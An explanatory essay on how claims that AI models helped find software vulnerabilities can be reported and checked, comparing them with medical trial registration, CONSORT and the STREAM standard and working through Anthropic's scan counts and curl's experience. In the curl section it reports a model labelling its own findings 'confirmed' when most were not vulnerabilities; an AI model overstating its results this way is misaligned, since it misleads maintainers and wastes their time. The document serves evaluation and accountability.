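# Reporting Standards for Claims That AI Helped Security Research

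## What a claim of AI uplift in security research says, and why it is hard to check

Security research is the search for flaws in software that an attacker could use. For decades people did this work by hand and with automated testing tools, and they now also use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Companies, laboratories and individuals announce that a model found a flaw, or thousands of flaws, or let someone do work they could not have done alone. These are claims of uplift, which is the difference between what a person or team achieves with access to AI and what they would achieve without it. Outsiders usually see a result and a short account of how it came about, but they cannot check the account.

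### The basic terms

The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known software flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read what they should not read, change what they should not change, or stop the product from working. Many bugs, such as one that misaligns a column of figures, do not meet this definition.

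An exploit is an input or program that lets an attacker use a vulnerability, for instance to take over the machine. A proof of concept may only show that the flaw exists, often by making the software crash. For example, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that crashes the program but that they expected to be hard to turn into a working exploit.

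Researchers who find a vulnerability normally follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maintainers privately, give them time to write a fix (usually 90 days) and publish the details later, ideally with a CVE record, a catalogue entry that gives the flaw an identifier such as CVE-2026-5194. This protects users, but it also means that for months hardly anyone except the finder and the maintainers can examine the evidence. When Carlini and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published their account in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found by the company's model. The researchers withheld the details of the rest and conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

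An AI system for security research includes a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions, memory and repeated attempts. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold: an isolated container holding the program and its source code, a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, and many copies of the model working on different files. Each copy read code, formed a guess, ran the program to test it, and either reported a bug or gave up. A reported bug is a candidate until someone other than the model has reproduced it and judged it to be a security problem, at which point it becomes a confirmed vulnerability. The transcript is the full record of the run, including the model's inputs and outputs, its tool calls and any messages from people.

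### Four kinds of claim

Most announcements make one or more of four claims.

1. "AI found this flaw." Carlini and colleagues credit Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD that lets a remote attacker crash the machine.
2. "AI found N flaws." Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, puts the haul at more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities.
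3. "AI made us k times faster." In the same report, several partners put the rise in their rate of bug-finding at more than tenfold.
4. "AI let a novice do it." Otto (2026), in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours with two free models.

Each of these omits something a reader needs. The OpenBSD bug came from a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. An announcement that gave only the $50 figure would be accurate but badly misleading.

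A count depends on who did the counting and on how many candidates they threw away. When the Linux news site LWN covered Mozilla's statement that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, one reader of LWN's *Firefox* (2026) remarked that 271 real flaws would look less impressive if Mozilla's staff had picked them out of 27,100 false ones. (Nothing suggests that they did. The reader's point was that the announcement gave no way to tell.)

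A speed-up is measured against a starting rate, but Anthropic's report gives none for the partners whose bug-finding rose tenfold. It is also unclear whether their earlier work was done without AI or with an older model, and a tenfold gain over no AI is a very different claim from a tenfold gain over an older model.

"Novice" can also mean different things. Carlini and colleagues mention Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They were still engineers at the company that built the model. Otto cannot code, but he writes about cybersecurity for a living and knew where to send a report.

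### Four questions

To judge any of these claims, a reader has to ask whether the finding is real, whether it is new, which part of the work the AI did, and what difference the AI made.

Otto's flaw is a good case to try these questions on because he published so much about it. An outside party validated the flaw within 24 hours of his report, and it received a CVE identifier, so it is real and, as far as anyone can tell, new. His diary partly answers the third question. Google's Gemini model suggested looking at WordPress plugins and then narrowed that to file utilities. Otto chose the plugin and searched its code for the strings the model told him to look for, without knowing what they meant. There is almost no evidence on the fourth question. Nobody knows how he would have fared with a search engine and a tutorial, or how many other beginners spent six hours with the same models and found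 nothing to publish. The article doesn't measure the models' effect, though it is quite believable that they made all the difference.

People often offer a working proof of concept as if it settled the whole matter. It settles the first question, and even there it needs some care. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, warn that a crash, a timeout or a success message from a tool does not by itself establish that an attacker could run code, or what caused the event. Their stricter test is

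$$D = V \wedge \neg N \wedge \neg F$$

where $V$ means that the warning signal appears in the vulnerable version of the software, $N$ that it appears in a matched harmless control, and $F$ that it appears in the fixed version, if one exists. The finding passes ($D$) only if the signal turns up in the first case and stays away in the other two. If the harmless control crashes as well, the likelier culprit is the test set-up.

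A proof of concept is only weak evidence that a flaw is new. It shows that the flaw is still present in the version tested, but someone else may already have reported it. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates as true positives, so a true positive there is not necessarily a new finding. Novelty also matters because a model that "finds" a known flaw may be remembering it from its training data, a reason Carlini and colleagues give for hunting unknown flaws.

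A proof of concept provides no information on the last two questions. The network packet that crashes OpenBSD would work the same way if a person had found the flaw unaided, or had spotted the suspicious lines and asked the model to finish the job. Carlini and colleagues state that the model needed no human help after the first prompt. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but the evidence for that statement has to come from transcripts and people's accounts. A CVE record doesn't answer these questions either, because it usually names the finder without separating the person's work from the model's.

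The same caution applies to claims that attackers used AI. In October 2026 the PHP project fixed two serious flaws, known as PHP2Shell, which researchers had investigated with AI help. Amazon's cloud division reported that attempts to exploit the flaws began before the public announcement. Syed and Khan rightly decline to infer from this that the attackers used AI, because a working attack is no better evidence of which tools its author used than a working proof of concept is.

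### Who relies on these claims

Overstated claims hurt maintainers first, because each overstated report takes hours they could have spent on a real flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes an April 2026 message in which Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, complained of a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. Wrongly dismissing a report is worse for users, because a maintainer who has learned to distrust AI-assisted reports may leave a real vulnerability open. Apple faced both problems. It capped the number of open reports in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid findings, after unvalidated AI output flooded the queue. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) relays the worry that the cap would delay credible reports too.

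Buyers must decide whether to pay for a tool or reorganise a security team around it. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), advised readers in June to put off any procurement or risk decision that rested on the claims for Mythos until Anthropic's promised report was open to independent review. That advice is sensible if the claims are hollow, because the buyer would otherwise pay a premium for something a cheaper model does as well. If the claims are sound, waiting delays a real benefit. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) examined public vulnerability records and found that firms with early access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.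 Mosk points out that the excluded firms had other AI tools, so the study compares Mythos with those tools and not with working without AI. That comparison is useful to a buyer choosing between models, but it doesn't show how much AI as such contributes.

Governments have already acted on such claims. Mosk recounts that the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about Anthropic's model, and that the Governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". A regulator who believes an inflated claim diverts money and attention from less dramatic threats and may restrict a tool that defenders could have used, while dismissing a true claim leaves the banks unprepared. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the AI safety claims with the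 largest consequences are often the ones that outsiders can least reproduce. They discuss a related kind of claim, that a model is safe enough to release, but use the Mythos launch as an illustration. They call Anthropic's disclosure regime the most cooperative one visible at the time. Anthropic published a technical report and outside bodies tested the model, but key parts of the risk report remained redacted and third parties still could not reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

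Safety evaluators, who advise on whether a model is too dangerous to release, depend on the meaning of "uplift". According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer's framework sets its danger threshold for cyberattacks at "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person, beyond what other public research and tools provide. The developer proposes to measure this with controlled trials, in which one group has the model and another does not, but the framework never specifies how much uplift is material. Evaluators may keep a useful model from defenders if they mistake a string of impressive anecdotes for uplift, or approve a model that exceeds the threshold if they dismiss the anecdotes.

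### Schneier and Ptacek

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) responded on 8 June to Anthropic's progress report. He accepted that Mythos was finding many vulnerabilities and that some were dangerous. But it bothered him that maintainers had patched almost none of them, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic wanted the public to take the details on trust. He also rejected the common view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do.

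Schneier does not dispute the general trend. In February he had published a post titled *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026). A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

Anthropic's report gives reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the flaws were still inside the 90-day window, some fixes are released unannounced, and several maintainers were so overloaded that they had asked the company to slow down. These are good reasons to withhold the technical details of an unpatched flaw, but much weaker reasons to omit the starting rate behind a tenfold speed-up, since publishing that rate would help no attacker. Anthropic has since published more, including running totals and a ledger of fingerprints for findings that are still secret, though the security firm VulnCheck found at one point that the totals and the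 ledger did not agree.

Schneier's other assertion, that Mythos is no better than its rivals, has held up less well. A commenter under his post noted that he could not know this without the data he accused Anthropic of withholding, and Mosk's comparison suggests that Mythos is better. But Anthropic chose which firms took part and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, so some of the increase in disclosures may reflect extra effort as well as a better model.

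Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, took the opposite view in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced on 8 February. He was answering people who had laughed off an earlier story, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), which covered 500 zero-days credited to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. He and Schneier were therefore arguing about different reports.

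Ptacek gave two arguments. The first is that vulnerability research may suit language models more than any other problem in software engineering. Flaws follow patterns, the public record of past flaws is enormous, and the work is a search in which the model can try something, watch what the program does and try again. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg hunts fit that description well. The second is that leading laboratories have no need to fake results, because they have vast sums of money and money buys results in vulnerability research.

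The first argument is strong, and events since February have borne it out. The second counts against fraud, but it also makes uplift harder to show. If money buys results, a rich laboratory could also get an impressive list of flaws by hiring excellent people to steer the model and sift its output, and the list would look the same. Ptacek gives good grounds to believe the flaws are real. Schneier's complaint is mostly about the fourth question, what difference this particular model made, so the two positions are compatible.

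Neither of them could point to an agreed way of reporting such claims. As of December 2026 there appears to be no general standard, though there are partial ones, such as the list of contents for an AI-assisted bug report in the Eclipse Foundation's *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* and the Open Source Security Foundation's guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI (OpenSSF, 2026).

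## How medicine made claims about method checkable

Medicine once had much the same problem with claims about drugs. A doctor who read about a trial in the 1990s could rarely check how the researchers had reached their result. Editors and statisticians responded with public registers of trials and a checklist for reporting them, and later added versions of the checklist for studies of AI. Other researchers have since found that these measures seem to help, but less than their supporters hoped, and that they do little where nobody enforces them.

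### What was wrong with trial reports

Most of the problems concerned randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, often a placebo, and then measure outcomes such as deaths or heart attacks in each group. The primary outcome is the one the trial is mainly meant to test, and the others are secondary.

Many clinical trials were never published. In *Clinical Trial Registration*, a September 2004 editorial, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which represents a group of leading journals, admitted that researchers and editors were most interested in trials that showed a large effect, less interested in those where a new treatment did worse than the old one, and least interested in inconclusive ones. Results that threatened somebody's financial interests were especially likely to stay hidden. Doctors usually change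 their practice on the evidence of many trials, so a reader who sees only the successes will be misled even if every published trial is honestly reported.

Researchers also switched outcomes. A trial that fails on its primary outcome will often succeed on something else, and if the paper presents that something else as the point of the trial, readers can't tell that the researchers picked it from a longer list. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers test it on $k$ independent outcomes, each with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The chance that at least one outcome crosses the threshold is

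$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

which comes to 46% for $k = 12$. (Half of these flukes would count against the drug. The chance of at least one in its favour is about 26%.) Twelve is a realistic number. The trials that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, examined had an average of 12.2 secondary outcomes each. Real outcomes overlap, because a drug that seems to prevent heart attacks will also seem to prevent hospital stays, so the true figure lies somewhere between 5% and 46%.

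Outcome switching was common. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of 27 earlier studies that compared planned outcomes with published ones. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in their primary outcome. Eight of the studies also checked how switching affected the results, and found that it favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

Finally, many papers described their methods too thinly for anyone to judge them. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, cite a sample of 616 trials that entered PubMed, the main index of medical papers, in December 2006. In 47% of them the authors did not define the primary outcome. In 66% they did not explain how they had generated the random sequence, and in 75% they did not explain how they had stopped staff from foreseeing the next assignment. (A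 doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo may be tempted to hold a very sick one back.)

### Registration

The editors decided to make researchers register each trial before it began. Registers already existed, but they were largely voluntary and contained only a small proportion of trials. For any trial that started enrolling patients after 1 July 2005, the eleven ICMJE journals would consider a paper only if the researchers had publicly registered the trial by the time the first patient enrolled.

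The register had to be free to read, searchable, open to anyone registering a trial, and run by a non-profit body. The editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine sponsors. Each entry had to include the treatment and the comparison, the hypothesis, definitions of the primary and secondary outcomes, the eligibility rules, the target number of patients, the key dates and the funding source.

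An entry like this stays on the register even if no paper follows, so it reveals trials that would otherwise be hidden. It also lets anyone compare the planned outcomes with those reported in the paper. The editors expected sponsors to object that registration would cause delay and show competitors their research plans, but argued that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks.

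The policy immediately increased registrations. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy, 22,714 a month after it took effect, and more than 40,000 by April 2007. Laine and colleagues, who were the ICMJE editors, concluded that registration had gone from the exception to the rule.

That was premature if the rule meant registering in advance. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that put the share of trials registered in advance at 3% in 2009 and 21% in 2013. More recent studies put the share at 59% for rheumatology trials and 69% for trials in Switzerland.

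### The CONSORT checklist and its flow diagram

A register entry records a trial's plan, and CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what the trial's report must include. It was first published in 1996 and revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) opens with a remark by the statistician Douglas Altman that readers should not have to "infer what was probably done".

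The CONSORT group surveyed 317 people over three rounds for the 2025 revision, including statisticians, trial investigators, journal editors and patient representatives, and then settled the contents with 30 invited experts. The new checklist has 30 items. A section on open science brings together the registration number, protocol, statistical analysis plan, data sharing, and funding and conflicts of interest.

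Other changes deal with differences between what a trial planned and what happened. Authors must now report important changes made after the trial started, including any outcome they had not planned, and give the reason. They must also describe the treatment as it was actually delivered, who delivered it, how closely patients kept to it and what other care they received. CONSORT does not measure a trial's quality, so a badly designed trial can satisfy the whole checklist if the paper describes the design accurately.

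The best-known part of CONSORT is the flow diagram, which accounts for everyone who entered the trial. For each group, it shows how many people were assigned, received the treatment and were analysed, as well as how many were lost and why. The 2016 trial by Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues is a convenient example, although it studied manuscripts instead of patients. It tested whether a website that generated a tailored CONSORT checklist would lead authors to write more complete reports. Its diagram can be described as follows.

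1. Authors from 46 journals registered 357 manuscripts. Two journals then withdrew, taking 33 manuscripts with them and leaving 324.
2. A computer assigned 166 manuscripts to the checklist tool and 158 to a control version, which could draw a flow diagram but gave no checklist.
3. The researchers excluded 72 manuscripts from the tool group and 55 from the control group, mostly because the manuscript turned out not to report a randomised trial.
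4. They analysed the remaining 94 manuscripts in the tool group and 103 in the control group.

The diagram shows that 39% of the manuscripts dropped out after assignment, and that the tool group lost a larger share (43%) than the control group (35%). The reasons were similar in both groups, so this is probably harmless. Without the diagram, a reader might see only the comparison of 94 manuscripts with 103 and be unable to judge whether the losses mattered.

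### Whether it worked

Heart research provides striking evidence for registration. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had registered before publication, whereas none of the earlier ones had.

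Registration may have stopped researchers from picking their best result. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to headline that result, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials would have counted as successes, which is close to the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin tested some rival explanations but drew no causal conclusion. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective alternative. Industry funding was common, but it would be expected to push results the other way. They could not rule out that routine heart care had improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help. The institute was also more closely involved in designing and running the later trials.

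Registration probably explains part of the drop in heart trials, but these 55 trials can't show how much. Registration and period coincide exactly in the sample, so there is no late unregistered trial or early registered one to compare. The study's tables also show that 12 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the 1997 law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Those trials registered before they published, but many must already have been under way when they registered, so this was a weaker form of registration than the one ICMJE later demanded. For comparison, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) had a significant primary result in favour of the treatment.

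Registration exposes switched outcomes only if somebody compares the register entry with the paper. Goldacre and colleagues did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, published over six weeks in late 2015. The team took the outcomes from a protocol or register entry dated before the trial began and looked for each one in the paper. CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome if they say so, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

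On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team found that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed correction and wrote to the journal about each one. The journals published 23 of these letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors defended practices that CONSORT forbids. Those at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, for instance, suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

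This was discouraging for CONSORT, but it is also the best argument for registration. Outsiders caught the 58 trials because they had dated plans to compare them with. Checking each trial took one to seven hours. Goldacre and colleagues also posted all their coding sheets, and the people they criticised used the sheets to find two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

Authors can also evade the registration rule itself. Blanco and colleagues followed 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Most had been registered late, by a median of 193 days, and 23 had never been registered. Journals later published 155 of the trials, and 96 of those appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE rules. Only about one in six of the published papers disclosed the problem. *The BMJ* had asked authors about registration, and 60 of the 72 late registrants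 who answered had wrongly said that they registered in advance. The figures show that an author whom a strict journal turns away can usually publish in a laxer one, but they don't show how common improper registration is, because *The BMJ*'s editors had already flagged these trials as suspect.

The largest body of evidence on the CONSORT checklist compares journals that endorse it with journals that do not. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, pooled 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was more complete in endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of those differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers had chosen. In one of the largest differences, authors in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe adequately how the next treatment assignment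 was concealed (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so something other than endorsement could explain better reporting. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have better editors or attract more careful authors, and reporting may have been improving everywhere. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* (2017) found that the average abstract covered 38% of the recommended items before CONSORT issued its guidance for abstracts and 45% afterwards. But the later figure was almost the same in journals that endorsed CONSORT (45.9%) and journals that did not (45.4%). A before-and-after comparison of endorsing journals alone would have attributed to endorsement a gain that also occurred in other journals.

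Turner and colleagues also defined "endorsement" loosely. They counted a journal as an endorser if it only recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, and they could not find out whether editors checked anything. For this reason, they call endorsement a weak intervention. Enforcement looks more promising. When the guidance for abstracts came out, reporting improved immediately in journals that actively enforced it, but not in journals that had no such policy.

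Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues ran the randomised trial that this literature lacked, but they tested a tool that gave authors a tailored checklist, not the effect of endorsement. Authors who received the checklist reported 51% of the items that the researchers scored, against 47% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2 to +10 percentage points. The trial was smaller than planned, but the interval still excludes the 15-point gain that the researchers had hoped for. More than a fifth of authors chose the wrong checklist. The tool also reached authors only when they were revising a finished paper, too late to record anything they had failed to record during their research.

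### Versions for AI

CONSORT has many extensions for particular kinds of trial, and medicine now has guidelines for studies in which the treatment or the test is an AI system. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials of such systems. Authors must state which version of the system they used, how they selected and handled its input data, what expertise its users needed, how people interacted with it, and how its output contributed to decisions. They must also report any analysis of the system's errors.

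DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the stage before a large trial, when a few clinicians first use an AI system on real patients. Developers may still be changing the system and clinicians are still learning to use it, so authors have to report both. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies that build or test a model to predict something about a patient, such as the risk of a stroke. It applies to models that use either ordinary statistics or machine learning.

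DECIDE-AI is arguably the closest of these to current security research, where a few skilled people use a model and a scaffold that may change from week to week. Readers of either kind of study need to know which version produced which result and how much the people contributed.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), published in August 2025, is the nearest equivalent to CONSORT for AI developers. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities and publish the results in model reports, also known as system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, whose group included researchers from the evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio, found that these reports often left out basic details of method. They consulted 23 experts and drew up a reporting standard, with 28 criteria in six groups, for one kind of test, benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge.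 They consider the standard relatively simple to extend to cybersecurity.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would point to it or rule it out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
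| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model, which safeguards were on, and how the testers got the best performance out of it |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and disagreements |

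Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so only 23 apply to a test with expert human graders and a human baseline.

Under STREAM, a grader gives a report one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For the human baseline, for example, the minimum includes how much time participants had and what resources they could use. Full marks also require the report to say how the testers motivated participants and how long they actually spent on a typical question. This information has to be in the model report itself, and a reference to another paper earns no credit. McCaslin and colleagues hold that a report that falls short on any applicable criterion does not give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the test. Like CONSORT, STREAM covers only the reporting, so a poor test can score well if it is reported fully.

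Two of its features go beyond what CONSORT offers. First, a developer may withhold a dangerous detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body provides a statement about it for the report. Second, for full marks on one of the interpretation criteria, the developer must say whether it told the public or a credible third party, such as one of these bodies, in advance which results would change its conclusion. This amounts to trial registration with the option of keeping the entry private.

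The evidence on CONSORT suggests that developers could endorse STREAM and change very little. STREAM's grading scheme offers some protection, because anyone can grade a published report with it without the developer's permission, much as Goldacre's team did with trials.

STREAM version 1 does not fully cover uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run such studies and offer preliminary advice on reporting them. They want authors to explain how they chose the task and how well it represents the real one, and to define words like "novice". A company that recruits its own employees as participants should say so, since employees may have more technical skill than the people the study is about.

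The group without AI is especially hard to control, because search engines now include AI answers and participants can open a chatbot at home. Authors should report what they did to prevent AI use in this group and any breaches they noticed. For the group with AI, they should state which models participants used, whether safeguards were on, and how much training and earlier experience participants had. If the study was small, they should also state what it lacked the statistical power to show.

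### What carries over to security research

The flow diagram carries over most easily. A team can start with every run of the model, then subtract what dropped out at each step and give the reason. For the OpenBSD bug described earlier, the top box would contain a thousand runs, so a reader would see at once that the $50 run was one of many. Drawing the diagram requires no advance plan and gives attackers no useful information. It needs some adapting because a patient remains one patient throughout a trial, whereas one run can produce several candidate flaws and twenty runs can find the same flaw. The author has to mark where the count changes from runs to candidates, and from candidates to distinct flaws.

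Security research can also use a checklist, though with different items. Much of CONSORT exists because nobody can treat the same patient twice. Concealing the next assignment and keeping doctors unaware of who got the placebo protect a comparison that researchers cannot easily repeat. A security researcher can run the same crash again, so these items do little to establish that a flaw is real. They become relevant when a claim about uplift rests on a comparison between groups of people. The items on what was delivered, by whom, and what changed along the way apply almost unaltered to a model and its scaffold. Security has no equivalent of the journal editor who can refuse to publish, since a company can announce a finding on its own website.

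Registration only partly suits security research, because discoveries are often unplanned. It suits a benchmark, a controlled trial of AI assistance, or a campaign in which a laboratory runs a model over a fixed list of projects. Before such a campaign, the team could register the list, the model version, the budget, the closing date and its definition of a confirmed vulnerability. Competitors would again be a concern, and a public list of targets might also interest attackers, so the entry might have to stay sealed until the work ends. If the team later changes its plan, it can declare the change, as CONSORT permits.

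The reporter Otto, by contrast, had no target to register before he started working with two chatbots, because they helped him choose it. ICMJE similarly exempted purely observational studies from registration, since the researcher in those studies does not decide who gets the treatment. Medicine's closest counterpart to a find like Otto's is the case report, a doctor's account of one striking patient. Doctors treat a good case report as a reason to run a trial, not as a measure of how well the treatment works. Readers can treat an unplanned discovery made with AI the same way.

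## Counting findings: candidates, confirmed flaws and fixes

Otto's single flaw was easy to count. A claim that AI found hundreds or thousands of flaws needs more care, because researchers can honestly report several very different totals for the same campaign.

Security researchers had this problem long before language models, with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones crash it. One bug can cause thousands of crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers and found that most counted crashing inputs, then used a rough rule to guess which shared a bug. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) gives an example of how badly this can mislead. On three test programs, the fuzzer MemLock produced far more "unique crashes" than AFL, the standard fuzzer. When the researchers traced the crashes to their causes, AFL had found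 four bugs and MemLock three.

Counting CVE records instead did not solve the problem. *SoK* followed up 339 records that 35 papers had claimed as discoveries. Only 43% were valid flaws that the maintainers had fixed or acknowledged. Maintainers had ignored 20%, another 11% were invalid, and 26% still had no public details. Six of the records described the same bug, which the program's maintainers never acknowledged.

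Anyone who claims that "AI found N vulnerabilities" should therefore state:

1. which stage N counts, from a model's first suspicion to a released fix
2. how many findings there were at every other stage
3. who confirmed the findings, by what definition, and how they chose which ones to review
4. how many distinct flaws remain without duplicates and flaws that somebody already knew about
5. how severe the flaws are according to someone other than the model

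### The stages on Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic (2026) publishes many of these numbers on a dashboard for its scans of open-source software. These are the counts on 2 November 2026, for findings from the preceding year.

| Stage | Count | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude reported a distinct crash or a suspected vulnerability |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm examined the candidate |
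| Valid | 6,009 | The firm judged the bug to be real (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | The maintainers received a finding that a firm had checked |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | The maintainers received a finding without that check |
| Total reported | 5,087 | The sum of the two rows above |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a fix |
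| Identifiers | 733 | 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub security advisories |

The largest of these numbers is sixty times the smallest, and any of them could appear in a headline after the words "AI found".

Findings reach maintainers by two routes. Six outside firms reproduce candidates, judge whether each is real and how severe it is, and write reports. Anthropic sends other findings straight to maintainers, sometimes because they have asked for unchecked findings, and warns that these may include false positives. The direct route accounts for 63% of all reports. Anthropic's figure of 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities counts reports sent, most of which no outside firm had checked. Roughly 28,000 candidates, three quarters of the total, have gone through neither route.

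A maintainer can acknowledge a report and still disagree with it. A patch is better evidence than an acknowledgment, and Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives. But patches lag behind reports, as described earlier, so 629 out of 5,087 should not be read as a 12% success rate.

The 733 identifiers also cannot be counted as 733 flaws, because one finding can have both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory. In the dashboard's lists, one FreeBSD finding has two CVE records, and one advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings.

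The dashboard also pools results from Mythos and other Claude models, so its totals cannot support claims about Mythos alone. It is still far more informative than the headline figure of more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's May update. That update gave no count of how many of the partners' findings a person had confirmed.

### What "valid" means

Anthropic counts any real bug as a true positive. This includes the already reported bugs mentioned earlier and any "won't fix", a bug that the maintainers will probably leave alone, for example because it involves an attack their project doesn't try to resist or sits in code that rarely runs. The broad definition is reasonable because the firms judge a finding before the maintainers have seen it and decided what to do. But the 94.2% therefore reflects only whether findings are real bugs, and not every real bug is a vulnerability.

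Results from curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, show how large that gap can be. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes the results after the project joined an Anthropic scanning service. The first email, on 5 November, reported 45 security vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted five (11%), all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

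Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the rate on the dashboard, but only 11% identified something the code's maintainers considered a vulnerability. Both percentages are correct, and a company could publish either as its "confirmation rate".

curl may be an extreme case. It is one of the most thoroughly tested programs written in C, so the flaws that remain are likely to be minor. Its maintainers had also recently raised their bar for a low-severity vulnerability. Still, Stenberg puts the share of "just a bug" reports at about 43% earlier in the year, against 80% in this batch.

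It also matters who confirmed a finding. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a report that the curl project received in May from someone with access to Mythos who had scanned its code. The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", but the word "confirmed" came from the model itself. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already covered.

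### Duplicates and known flaws

A team can count the same flaw twice, or count a flaw that an outsider had already found. It should remove both kinds of duplicate from N and report how many of each it removed.

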